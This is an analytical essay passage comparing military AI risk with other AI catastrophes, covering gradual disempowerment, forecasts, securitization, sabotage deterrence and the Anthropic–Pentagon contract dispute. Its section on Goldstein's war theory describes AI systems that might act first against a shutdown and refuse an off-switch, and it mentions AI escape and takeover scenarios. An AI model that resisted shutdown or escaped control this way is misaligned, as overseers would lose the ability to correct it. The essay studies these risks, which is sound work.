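Autonomous weapons would make a coup easier, so limits on military AI would help. But those limits might not stop plotters who control the armed forces or don't need them. The resulting dictatorship could also kill a great many people without a war, as Stalin's and Mao's did.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe how people could lose control even if nobody tried to take it from them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so both have reasons to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and content. These reasons would weaken if AI could do nearly every job better and more cheaply.

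The process could go roughly like this:

1. Companies replace workers with AI, because those that don't will lose business to those that do.
2. Governments come to depend on taxes from AI companies instead of taxes on wages.
3. Strikes and protests become less effective, since neither companies nor governments need most people's work.
4. The owners of AI spend more on lobbying and persuasion, and voters find it harder to change course.

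This can happen without any AI system deceiving anyone. Bengio and colleagues describe a related possibility, "passive" loss of control, in which people come to rely so heavily on AI for important decisions that they no longer really govern themselves.

Oil-rich countries are a partial precedent. Governments funded by oil revenue instead of taxes are often less accountable to their citizens. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests good institutions can survive such a change if they are in place first.

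Direct evidence is still thin, and the effects seen so far are not close to a loss of political power. Bengio and colleagues found no effect of AI on overall employment up to late 2025, although demand for early-career workers had fallen in some occupations, such as writing. Early studies also suggest that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking.

Voters in some countries seem likely to notice the danger and tax AI companies while they still have the power to do so. But each government would worry about driving the industry abroad or falling behind a rival. Military competition adds to this pressure, so a more peaceful world would help, but the commercial pressure would remain and could be enough to deter governments from imposing the tax.

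How bad the result would be is also debatable. People could lose most of their influence and still live comfortably. That wouldn't be an existential catastrophe as defined here unless it later led to extinction or a permanent collapse. But people who had lost their influence could do little to prevent either.

### Would a conflict with AI be a war?

A defender of the military view could reply that if AI systems turned against humanity, that would be a war. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applies Fearon's theory of war to this possibility. Goldstein assumes that AI systems have goals that conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and are about as powerful as humanity. Goldstein gives three reasons why the two sides might fight instead of reaching a deal.

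Information failures are Fearon's disagreements about who would win. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of the resources in dispute. If each side thinks it has a 50% chance of winning, each expects 40% of the resources from fighting, and there is room for a deal. But if each thinks it has a 70% chance, each expects 56%. Those two shares add up to 112%, so no division can satisfy both. In general, if the sides put their own chances of winning at a and h, and war destroys a share d, they cannot agree when

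(a + h) × (1 − d) > 1

Goldstein thinks disagreement is especially likely with AI because its abilities are hard to measure, there are no past wars between people and AI to learn from, and people may underestimate it.

Shifts in power create the commitment problem described earlier. If people expect AI systems to become much stronger, they have a reason to shut the systems down now, and the systems have a reason to act first. Some compromises would also shift power, such as AI systems agreeing to an off-switch, which would leave them weaker in every later dispute.

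Goldstein's third cause is a lack of focal points. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies limit wars by recognising obvious lines, such as a river, the difference between soldiers and civilians, or the first use of nuclear weapons. AI systems might have no civilians or territory to protect, and their data centres might be inside human cities, so the two sides would have few such lines. In Goldstein's example, fighting a limited war is better for each side only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to show restraint. Without obvious lines, both sides may be less confident than that, which makes a war more likely to become total, whatever started it.

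The analysis is useful because it shows how conflict could break out even if both sides behaved rationally. It also gives people a reason to make AI easier to measure and understand, whether or not they think AI will ever want to fight. But it does not cover misuse, a human coup or gradual disempowerment. It also does not apply to AI vastly more powerful than people, which might have no need to bargain. Goldstein compares that situation to people stepping on anthills.

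Whether such a conflict is a war depends partly on the definition. Goldstein counts any large-scale, sustained, violent conflict fought for a goal, including one started by a single superintelligent system. Under that definition, many of the deaths might count as war deaths if disasters are classified by how people die. But Goldstein also argues that the things that usually keep human enemies from fighting, or from fighting without limits, might be missing, so the history of war would be a poor guide to the risk.

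Calling the conflict a war would not make armies the right institutions to prevent it. Wargames are the only one of Goldstein's main proposals that a defence ministry would obviously lead. The others include measuring AI's abilities better, limiting how fast those abilities grow, allowing AI systems to own property and make contracts, and perhaps giving them a territory in Antarctica.

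## Should a danger that has recurred outrank one that has never happened?

People have fought wars for thousands of years, but no AI system has ever wiped out a city. The most natural reason to rank the military danger first is that a danger with a long record deserves priority over one without. This rule is sensible for an insurer but less reliable for new technology. It also supports the military argument less than it seems to, because military AI is new as well.

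### What the record of war can support

A vivid story about a machine killing everyone can seem more probable than it is. A base rate, meaning how often something has happened in the past, is a starting point for estimating risk that doesn't depend on imagination. The great powers have fought about two wars per century for five hundred years, so anyone who thinks another is nearly impossible has to explain what has changed.

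The causes of war also seem to persist. 80,000 Hours lists five that the economist Chris Blattman proposes in *Why We Fight* (2022). Two of them, uncertainty and commitment problems, are Fearon's. The other three are that leaders may misjudge the enemy, gain from a war while others suffer, or want revenge or glory, and AI would not obviously make them want glory less.

However, this is a record of war, and the military argument is about how AI changes war. AI has never started a great-power war or turned a small war into a global catastrophe. The claim that it will has no more precedent than the claim that AI will escape human control. We can learn from history that great-power war is still possible, but not how much likelier or deadlier AI will make it.

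### Dangers without a record

In July 1945 nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war, so a forecaster who relied only on the record would have seen almost no chance of one destroying a city the following month. Even people close to a new technology can misjudge how soon it will arrive. *#72* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview with the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, recounts that the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility" in 1939. Within four years he was running the first reactor. Two years before Wilbur Wright achieved powered flight, he thought it was at least fifty years away.

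But ignoring the record doesn't work well either. Someone in 1945 who reasoned only from what the bomb could do might have expected a nuclear war long before now, as many people did.

The longer a catastrophe goes without happening, the stronger the evidence that its risk is low. Ord uses this reasoning to estimate the risk of extinction from natural disasters such as asteroids and volcanoes. Our species has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1% chance of causing extinction in each century, the chance of surviving all 2,000 would be 0.99^2000, or about one in 500 million. The natural risk must therefore be much lower, and Ord thinks it is below one in 2,000 per century.

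This method is of little use for nuclear weapons. If they carried a 10% chance of extinction per century, humanity would still have had a 92% chance of surviving the 80 years since 1945. The method is even less useful for AI agents able to break into companies' computers, because their record is only a year or two long.

Extinction poses a further problem because no living species can find its own extinction in its past. If people on 90 of 100 planets like ours went extinct within a century of inventing some technology, people on the other ten would see no extinction in their history and might conclude that the technology was safe. Philosophers disagree about how much to allow for this, partly because a person is more likely to be alive if the technology is safe. The problem nearly disappears for smaller catastrophes. A war that kills ten million people leaves more than 99% of humanity alive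 to record it, so the record of such wars is fairly trustworthy, while the absence of past extinctions is much weaker evidence about new technology.

### What is AI an example of?

To use a base rate, a forecaster has to decide which past events are similar enough to count. This is the reference-class problem, and it is hard even for nuclear weapons. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a history of unusually accurate predictions, estimated the chances of various catastrophes. Most forecasters who discussed a base rate for nuclear catastrophe put it at zero, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki were too small to qualify. Others counted any hostile use of nuclear weapons, which gave one or two events in 77 years. Some then excluded the Second World War as exceptional, which returned the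 count to zero. One team noted that such choices could change an estimate by a factor of ten or more.

The absence of a nuclear catastrophe so far is compatible with almost any forecast for this century. Some forecasters used the "rule of three", under which an event that has not happened in n years probably has a yearly chance below 3/n. After 77 years without a nuclear catastrophe, that limit is about 4%. A constant yearly chance of 4% would make one about 95% likely by 2100.

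AI is harder still, because people disagree about what kind of thing it is.

If we class AI as a weapon, its closest relatives are gas, germs and nuclear bombs, which have probably killed fewer than a million people in war. This comparison suggests that AI would cause few deaths in most decades and dangerous accidents inside armed forces, with a small chance of an enormous death toll in a single war. Anyone who accepts the comparison will find the military argument fairly convincing.

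If AI resembles industrial technologies such as steam power, electricity, cars and chemicals, we should expect many small accidents, an occasional disaster like Bhopal, and safety rules that arrive late. No industrial accident has come close to killing ten million people. But road accidents kill more than a million people a year, so an ordinary technology can kill ten million within a decade without any single event that historians would call a catastrophe.

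Ord treats advanced AI as a new kind of agent and cites humanity as the precedent. Humans control the future of blackbirds and orangutans because humans are more intelligent and better at working together. Something more intelligent than humans could take that control from them. In an interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord puts the chance of developing such an AI within a century at about 50%, and the chance that humanity then loses control of its future at 20%, which gives a 10% chance of existential catastrophe.

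This class has too few members to provide much of a base rate. It also looks less bleak if it includes governments and companies, which are artificial agents of a sort. They can do things no individual can, and people have controlled them with mixed success.

The best choice of class may change as AI changes. Four years after his book on existential risk, Ord observed in *The Precipice Revisited* that language models were not inherently agents, so the scenario he had worried about most did not directly apply to them. He expected people to build agents out of them, and companies have since done so. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face fit the agent class better than either of the others, though most everyday uses of AI still look like industrial technology.

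A person can give some weight to more than one class. Suppose someone thinks the agent class has a 10% chance of being the right one. If it is right, they expect a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe outside war, and if it is wrong, no chance at all. Their overall estimate is then 1%. They can therefore think AI is very probably an ordinary technology and still have reason to worry about loss of control.

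### A worked comparison

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a great-power war this century, and 5% of such wars become global catastrophes. The chance of a catastrophic great-power war is then 40% × 5%, or 2%. If AI raises that by half, to 3%, it adds one percentage point of risk through war.

| Chance of an AI catastrophe that doesn't involve war | Risk that AI adds through war | Which is larger? |
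|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 percentage point | War, by a factor of ten |
| 1% | 1 percentage point | Neither |
| 10% | 1 percentage point | The non-military danger, by a factor of ten |

Only the 40% has decent support from history, and it is close to Clare's estimate of 45% by 2100. The 5% has much weaker support. Together, Clare's figures and the Metaculus forecasts implied that about 60% of great-power wars would kill more than ten million people. That is probably too high, but if we used 60% instead of 5%, AI would add 12 percentage points, and war would be the larger danger in every row. The assumption that AI raises the risk by half is a pure guess. If AI prevented more wars than it caused, its contribution through war would be negative.

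The table also treats all global catastrophes as equally bad. If a catastrophic war killed 100 million people on average and a non-military AI catastrophe killed a billion, the two dangers would be equal in the first row instead of the second. Ord gives one reason to expect such a difference. He knows of no scientifically established way for an all-out nuclear war with current arsenals to cause human extinction, though he expects the arsenals to grow.

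### How forecasters compare the dangers

Several groups have estimated the risk from AI alongside other risks. Aird (2020) collected many of the older estimates in a database, including Ord's and those from a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk. The tournament's figures for AI come from a summary by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Forecasters | Outcome | AI | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pandemics |
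|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference participants, 2008 | Extinction by 2100 | 5% | 1% | 2% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 0.01% |
| Tournament specialists, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.55% | not given |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 4% | 0.8% |
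| Tournament specialists, 2022 | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | 12% | 8% | not given |

The specialists' AI estimates come from AI experts and their nuclear estimates from nuclear experts, so no single group of specialists compared the two risks. Ord also warned that his numbers were meant only to be the right order of magnitude. Still, all the sets of estimates give AI a higher chance than nuclear weapons of causing extinction or an existential catastrophe. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, which fits the idea that a nuclear war would be terrible but survivable.

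These figures are now history. The tournament ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the newest comparable survey, which a standing panel answered in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median chance of such a catastrophe from any cause was 15% in the rapid scenario. Experts attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI in that scenario, and roughly 30% in the slow one.

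So it matters a great deal which scenario is closer to the truth. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fits best. That is a forecast of the panel's opinions, not a 23% chance of rapid progress. AI has improved greatly since the panel began, so the figures for the rapid scenario may deserve more weight now.

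None of these forecasts separates military AI from other AI. If a faulty AI warning system started a nuclear war, a forecaster could reasonably count the deaths under AI, nuclear weapons or both. Some panelists attributed most of the risk to AI because they expected it to be involved in nearly every kind of catastrophe. Others thought the main non-AI dangers would remain substantial on their own.

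The panel said more about the causes of a much smaller event, one in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert thought this 62% likely by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70%. Forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and next most often from military systems.

The 0.1% row of the worked comparison now looks too low. Even assuming slow AI progress, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than 800 million people at 2%. War would have to account for at least 95% of that risk to leave no more than 0.1% for everything else. Choosing between 1% and 10% is much harder.

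### How far apart the estimates are

Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade is at the high end. It is at least twice the 5% chance that the panel's median expert, assuming rapid progress, gave for a lesser catastrophe by 2050, and more than 300 times what the tournament's superforecasters gave for extinction by AI by 2050. ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), citing the BBC, reports that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models "low" but worries that AI might soon begin to improve itself.

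Other well-known estimates are in a similar range but don't always refer to the same outcome. Axios reports that Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, and that Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Aird also lists a much lower estimate, 0.05% over the next century, which James Fodor made in reply to Ord's 10%. That is a 200-fold difference, which is very large even though Fodor's figure covers only one route to disaster.

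People in the field call such a number their "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine it. Some of the people who give these numbers agree. Aird's database includes a 2019 estimate by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, that humanity can expect to lose 10% of the future's value by failing to align AI. Christiano called it "kind of a random number" and said he would give different numbers if asked again.

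It is hard to know whom to trust. Hubinger studies the problem every day, but people who already expect disaster are more likely to choose that job. Superforecasters have a good record, but mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within a few years. In the tournament, the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts also tended to give lower risk estimates. Among AI experts, the top fifth on that measure gave a median extinction risk of 0.24% by 2100, compared with 3% for the whole group. But that top fifth was only five people, and someone can be good at guessing colleagues' opinions and still be wrong about AI.

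Hubinger's figure is therefore best read as one informed researcher's view. It doesn't establish that the 10% row is correct, and the superforecasters' much lower numbers from 2022 don't rule that row out.

### When the smaller danger deserves more work

Even a reliable ranking of the dangers wouldn't show where extra effort would do the most good. That also depends on tractability, which is how much of a danger more work could remove, and on neglect, which is how little work people already do. A rough formula is

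benefit of an extra dollar = risk × share of the risk that doubling the spending would remove ÷ current spending

Here is another invented example, starting from the 10% row:

| | Military AI | Other AI dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 1 percentage point | 10 percentage points |
| Share removed by doubling the spending | 10% | 2% |
| Current spending | $50 million | $1 billion |
| Risk removed by an extra $50 million | 0.1 points | 0.01 points |

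The non-military danger is ten times larger, but the extra money does ten times as much good when spent on the military one. Different inputs could just as easily reverse the result in the 0.1% row, where war is the larger danger.

The evidence on whether war is neglected is mixed. 80,000 Hours considers it much less neglected than some other major problems, because thousands of people in governments, universities and think tanks already work on it. But Maas and colleagues found few researchers studying how military AI could cause a global catastrophe. Ord reports that the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on preventing nuclear war, stopped supporting the field, and that some experts had to find other careers.

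The tournament's organisers also asked forecasters how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, how they would assign 100 new researchers, and how they would spend $50 billion in a world that was not yet doing anything about them. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, yet they gave AI the largest share of both the extra money and the researchers. They put nuclear weapons first only when they divided the $50 billion after the tournament. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded. They may also have cared most about extinction, which they thought AI was more likely than nuclear weapons to cause.

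There is also some evidence on tractability. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies continued as usual, and if they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

| Kind of risk | As usual | With pragmatic efforts |
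|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition to develop AI | 16.6% | 7% |

These percentages look alarming partly because the threshold is low. An outcome counts if it causes more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy. The "weapons and cyberattacks" category also includes criminals and terrorists, so it isn't a measure of military risk.

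The reductions are more informative. Experts thought pragmatic efforts would remove more than half of the risk from competition, but only about two-fifths of the risk from weapons and cyberattacks. If they are right, slowing the race could be more worthwhile than its place in the first column suggests. Saeri and colleagues caution that different experts may have imagined different policies, and that the larger risks had more room to fall.

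### War as a risk factor

Competition to develop AI is partly a military matter, even when nobody is fighting. A risk factor raises the chance of several catastrophes without having to cause one itself, and great-power rivalry is a good example. Ord thinks great-power war adds more than one percentage point to the existential risk of the next century, at least ten times the 0.1% he assigns to nuclear war. Most of that added risk must therefore come from other sources, such as new weapons or a loss of cooperation.

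Rivalry can create danger without a direct war, as it did during the Cold War, when the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 in 1950 to more than 64,000 in 1986. Tension also makes it harder to cooperate on unrelated problems. 80,000 Hours gives two examples from 2022. China withdrew from climate talks with the United States in a dispute over Taiwan, and after the invasion of Ukraine, Russia's delegation reportedly hampered efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention.

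Rivalry could affect AI in the same two ways. A government that fears falling behind may discourage companies from delaying a model to test it further, and it may refuse an agreement that would let both sides slow down. American officials have already answered calls for a slowdown by pointing to China. If a company then released a system it couldn't control, the disaster would be a loss of control, but military rivalry would have helped cause it.

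However, competition between companies, like rivalry between states, is a reason to hurry. Ord describes a race between AI laboratories that in 2023 became a race between some of the world's largest companies. Those companies would still compete for customers even if the United States and China became friendly.

Because the dangers share causes, the benefits of removing each cause can't simply be added. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI adds one percentage point of risk through war and three through loss of control, and that one of those three exists only because rivalry leads companies to skip safety tests. Ending the rivalry would remove two points, the one from war and the one from skipped tests. Making AI reliably controllable would remove three. Those reductions add up to five points, although the total risk is only four, because either remedy would remove the point from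 skipped tests.

In this example, people could correctly attribute half of the danger to great-power rivalry and three-quarters of it to loss of control. Even someone who fears only loss of control would have good reason to work on US-China relations. 80,000 Hours thinks people who understand both geopolitics and the risks of advanced AI are especially scarce.

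## What changes when governments treat AI as a national security matter?

Rivalry between great powers can make AI more dangerous even in peacetime, and how officials describe AI can strengthen or weaken that rivalry. Calling AI a national security matter can bring it money and attention that an ordinary policy problem would not get, but it can also make caution look disloyal.

### How an issue becomes a security issue

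Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde explained this process in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They called it securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. It goes roughly like this:

1. Someone with authority, usually a political leader or an official, declares that something valuable might not survive. It is usually a nation, but it can also be an economy, a religion or the human species.
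2. The speaker argues that ordinary politics is too slow or weak to deal with the threat, and asks for exceptional measures such as secrecy, emergency spending or the suspension of normal rights.
3. An audience accepts or rejects the claim. Depending on the measure, the audience may be voters, legislators, judges or other officials.
4. If the audience accepts it, the government can do things that would normally be illegal or politically impossible.

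Declaring a threat is only an attempt at securitization. Coxon's warning about AI reached a huge audience, but the politicians who could have ordered exceptional measures disagreed about whether the danger was real. Warnings about China have been more successful, at least with the Trump administration.

The threats can still be real under this theory, since someone would have to persuade a government to act even if an asteroid were on its way. But Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally thought it better to keep issues in ordinary politics, where people can argue about them openly. That seems right for most issues, but less clearly so for a danger that could become irreversible before a legislature finishes debating it, as people like Hubinger think AI could.

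### Securing a nation or securing humanity

The political scientist Nathan Sears applied this theory to threats to all of humanity. In his 2023 doctoral dissertation, he distinguished between securing a nation and securing humanity. A government trying to secure its nation asks whether a rival will get a dangerous technology first, while one trying to secure humanity asks whether anyone should have the technology and treats its rivals as necessary partners.

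Sears argued that great powers often fail to protect humanity because of their rivalry. They usually own the most dangerous technology, so little can be done without their agreement, but each worries that restraint will leave it weaker than the others. Leaders are therefore warned both that the technology endangers humanity and that a rival may get ahead, and they tend to act on the second warning. For example, the Baruch Plan failed partly because neither superpower would risk leaving the other ahead.

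On this account, failure is likely but not inevitable, since the superpowers later agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. It also shows why "treat AI as a security issue" is ambiguous advice. Someone who wants governments to take extinction seriously might get AI onto a national security council's agenda, and the council might then conclude that the country must build superintelligence before China does.

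### What a security frame offers

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known case for treating AI as a national security matter. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, a data company that has worked for the US military. They identify three threats to national security: rival states, terrorists and AI systems that escape human control.

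One advantage is more funding. The Manhattan Project used 0.4% of US economic output, and the same share today would be more than $100 billion. Few civilian safety programmes are likely to get that much, though a defence ministry might spend most of it on making AI more powerful.

Security agencies also have relevant expertise. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track advanced AI chips as they track enriched uranium, using export licences, on-site inspections and tamper-evident cameras. They also want companies to protect the files that make up their most capable models from spies and thieves. Companies competing to release products may underinvest in this protection, and intelligence agencies know more than most companies about how a foreign government would try to steal the files.

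Some secrecy is useful too. If a laboratory discovers that its model can design a dangerous pathogen, publishing the details could help terrorists. A government with secure channels can warn the people who need to know without telling everyone else.

Attention from heads of state may matter most, because only they can settle a dispute between a defence ministry that wants speed and a regulator that wants more tests, or negotiate limits with a rival leader. But the benefit depends on what the leader believes. A president convinced that the main danger is losing to China can use the same authority to overrule the regulator.

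### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, modelled on the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War. They reject a voluntary pause because they think armed forces want exactly the abilities it would forbid. They also reject a government project to build superintelligence first, because they think rivals would respond if one country tried to gain permanent dominance.

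Suppose country A is close to building superintelligence. If A loses control of it, country B is in danger along with everyone else. If A keeps control, B is at A's mercy. Either way, B has a reason to stop the project, and if A expects this, it shouldn't start.

B could begin by spying on A's project. It could then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. After that, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power through the internet, and finally bomb the data centre or threaten something else that A values. Hendrycks and colleagues think the early steps are so easy that MAIM already describes the situation between the leading AI powers.

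Hendrycks and colleagues think that deterrence through the threat of sabotage needs maintenance. They say countries should tell each other what would provoke an attack, build large data centres far from cities, and avoid burying them where nobody can reach them. Countries should also allow enough inspection to show whether a data centre is running ordinary chatbots or being used in an attempt at dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage will persuade countries to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse.

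The comparison with nuclear deterrence breaks down over the size of the punishment. Let G be what A gains if its project succeeds, L what it loses if B stops the project, and s the chance that B stops it. Racing is a bad bet for A only when

s > G / (G + L)

| Punishment | Gain from success (G) | Loss if stopped (L) | Chance of being stopped needed to deter A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of the project | 100 | 20 | 83% |
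| Nuclear retaliation | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |

The numbers are invented, but the difference in scale is realistic. Nuclear retaliation is so terrible that even a small chance of it should deter a rational leader. Losing a data centre is far less bad, and the prize is enormous, so B's sabotage has to be very reliable to deter an attempt. B could threaten more than the data centre, but then it would be relying on the threat of war, which MAIM was supposed to make less necessary.

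Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects might not be a reliable deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues say that satellites can easily find undeclared data centres, but Koopmanschap and Barten found that this is true only of large ones. Secret sabotage can also delay a project without deterring the rival government from trying again, if that government thinks its training run failed because of a software bug.

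B also has to decide when to act, a familiar problem in preventive war, and it could have very little time. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help. If that made research ten times faster, B would have about five weeks to notice and respond to a year's worth of progress, so it might attack early to be safe.

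Some people dismiss a pause treaty partly because countries have no way to verify it. But a government needs much the same information to decide whether to attack another country's data centre. An inspector who wrongly suspects cheating causes a diplomatic dispute, whereas bombing a data centre on a false suspicion may cause a war.

MAIM is more convincing as a warning about what rivals might do than as a plan for stability. If governments are likely to consider sabotage anyway, it makes sense for them to agree in advance on what would provoke it and to keep data centres away from cities. Those measures would help even if the threat of sabotage deterred no one.

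### Racing and lower standards

The first argument against treating AI as a national security matter is that it may lead governments to take greater risks. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves fear that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative were falling behind. Before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. A 10% chance is more than 30,000 times that limit.

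Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that safety standards are already falling. They say that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have used talk of an arms race with China, and of existential risk, to speed up military adoption. In their view, people who call AI as dangerous as nuclear technology are abandoning the safety methods that engineers developed for that technology.

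Their main example of those methods is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civilian nuclear power. Starr argued that technical experts should estimate how likely a system is to harm people, but a democratic society should decide how much harm it will accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life.

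Khlaaf and West think AI companies now do both jobs. The companies also use terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" more loosely than safety engineers do, so a system can sound as if it has passed a demanding test when it hasn't. In safety engineering, a safety case must show that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use, which is hard to do for a general-purpose model that might both summarise emails and recommend targets. Khlaaf and West add that military standards often influence civilian ones, so weaker standards could spread to hospitals and power stations.

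The claim about arms-race talk is persuasive, since American officials have openly used China as a reason not to slow down. The claim about existential risk needs more qualification. A 10% chance of extinction within a decade is about 1% a year, or 10,000 expected deaths per million people each year. That is 100 times Starr's upper limit, and even a 0.1% chance within a decade would reach the limit. Someone who believed these estimates and used Starr's method would want AI companies to slow down or stop. Extinction warnings support faster adoption only when combined with the claim that a less responsible rival will build the technology anyway.

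Khlaaf and West mainly analyse arguments and definitions. They don't measure how quickly armed forces would have adopted AI without talk of extinction, so their causal claim is plausible but unproven.

Treating something as a national security matter can also reduce public scrutiny, as the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak and the strike on the school in Minab show. Classification rules protect the public when they keep methods for making pathogens secret, but officials can use the same rules to hide failures, which mostly protects the people responsible.

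### Would states compete anyway?

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that no choice of words can prevent competition. They argue that each state must maintain its own strength because no world government protects it, and that AI will affect both armies and economies. On this view, refusing to discuss AI as a security issue would leave governments less prepared without making their rivals friendlier.

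The way officials describe AI can affect which tests a government requires, which contracts it signs and how it treats people who object, even if it can't end the rivalry between the United States and China. Armed forces used AI long before the current debate, and China would not stop developing it because American officials changed their vocabulary. But states can compete more or less recklessly. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere and limited their missiles while they remained enemies.

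### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, a dispute over contract terms turned into a fight over whether an American AI company was a threat to national security. The fullest public account is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic allowed uses including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but its terms always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon didn't treat these limits as a security problem at first. It gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

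That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law was not written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon held that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military operations. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into all the department's AI contracts, in a memo that contrasted "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism".

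On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. It is hard to see how both threats could be justified, because forcing Anthropic to supply Claude implies that the military needs a product the supply chain label would mark as too dangerous to use.

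Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two laws. On 4 March Emil Michael, the official who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei "I think we are very close here" about their draft contract.

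Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. The D.C. Circuit ruled in September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the court's reasoning.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a risk under the law? | An adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who might manipulate a product |
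| Does motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No, the company had refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic have a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes, the later chance was enough |
| Result | The court struck down the designation | The court upheld the designation, by two votes to one |

The first two differences come from the laws themselves, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with how Lin applied the narrower law. The disagreement over retaliation is more serious, though the courts were examining somewhat different actions. Lin also ruled on Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, which went much further than excluding a product from military systems.

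The courts also assessed the danger differently. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Lin found no evidence that it could, because Anthropic cannot reach a model once the military has installed it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before approving it. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The D.C. Circuit's majority answered that the Pentagon would eventually need new versions, and that Anthropic shapes how each one behaves. It allowed Hegseth to exclude Claude entirely instead of examining each use.

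That is a reasonable argument for changing suppliers, which Lin agreed the Pentagon could do, but a weaker one for calling one supplier a security threat, because every AI company shapes its new models. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered deceptive or subversive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

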